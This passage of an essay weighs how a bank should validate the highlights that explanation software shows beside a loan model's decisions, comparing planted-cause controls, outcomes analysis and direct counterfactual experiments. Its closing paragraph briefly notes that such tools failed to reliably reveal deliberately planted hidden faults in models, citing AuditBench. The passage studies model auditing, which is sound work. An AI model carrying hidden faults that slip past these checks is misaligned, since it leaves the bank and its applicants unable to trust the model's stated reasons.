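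Much of the expense is also avoidable. The reviewer can run the deletion comparison before anyone trains a copy, and stop if the highlight fails. Only a bank that cites blank highlights as evidence needs the planted-cause tests, so a bank that shows the highlight to underwriters as a hint can skip them. A vendor with 50 client banks could pay an outside laboratory to run the controls once for all of them, since the guidance allows outside parties to validate vendor products. Each bank would still have to check that the laboratory, not the vendor, chose the planted names, and that the laboratory tested the version the bank uses.

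### Testing the decisions instead

A more serious objection is that the bank should care about the model's decisions, not the highlights that software displays beside them. The agencies' guidance describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If the loans the model approves are repaid as expected and the applications it refers turn out to be risky, a critic might question whether highlights add anything.

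Outcomes show whether the model predicts well but not why. A bank may be unable to defend a model that refers applicants from poor towns, even if it predicts defaults accurately. The bank also never learns whether applicants it declined, such as the baker, would have repaid, so it has no outcomes to compare for them.

The objection is much stronger when the critic proposes direct experiments on the model. To find out whether the town matters, the reviewer can change the town in a few hundred applications and count the decisions that change. This measures what the bank cares about. It needs no attribution, baseline or planted copies, and it doesn't assume that results on planted causes carry over to learned ones. If the reviewer can state a suspicion and write it into an application, the direct experiment is better evidence than a highlight and should come first in the budget.

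This also works for individual reasons. If the bank plans to tell the baker that missed payments were the problem, the reviewer can replace "missed two payments" with "made all payments" and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, that supports the stated reason. If it doesn't, the flood alone may be enough to produce the recommendation, so the reviewer would have to change both the payments and the flood before calling the reason false.

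Direct experiments can't test for causes that nobody has thought of, and this is the best argument for having an explanation method. A highlight might show the reviewer, for example, that the model reacts to the time stamp on a pasted email. But tools of this kind did not reliably reveal hidden faults in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues or in *AuditBench*. If a highlight includes a surprising word, it is worth following up with an experiment. A long run of unsurprising highlights is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden fault, unless the software has already found faults of that kind that were deliberately planted in models.
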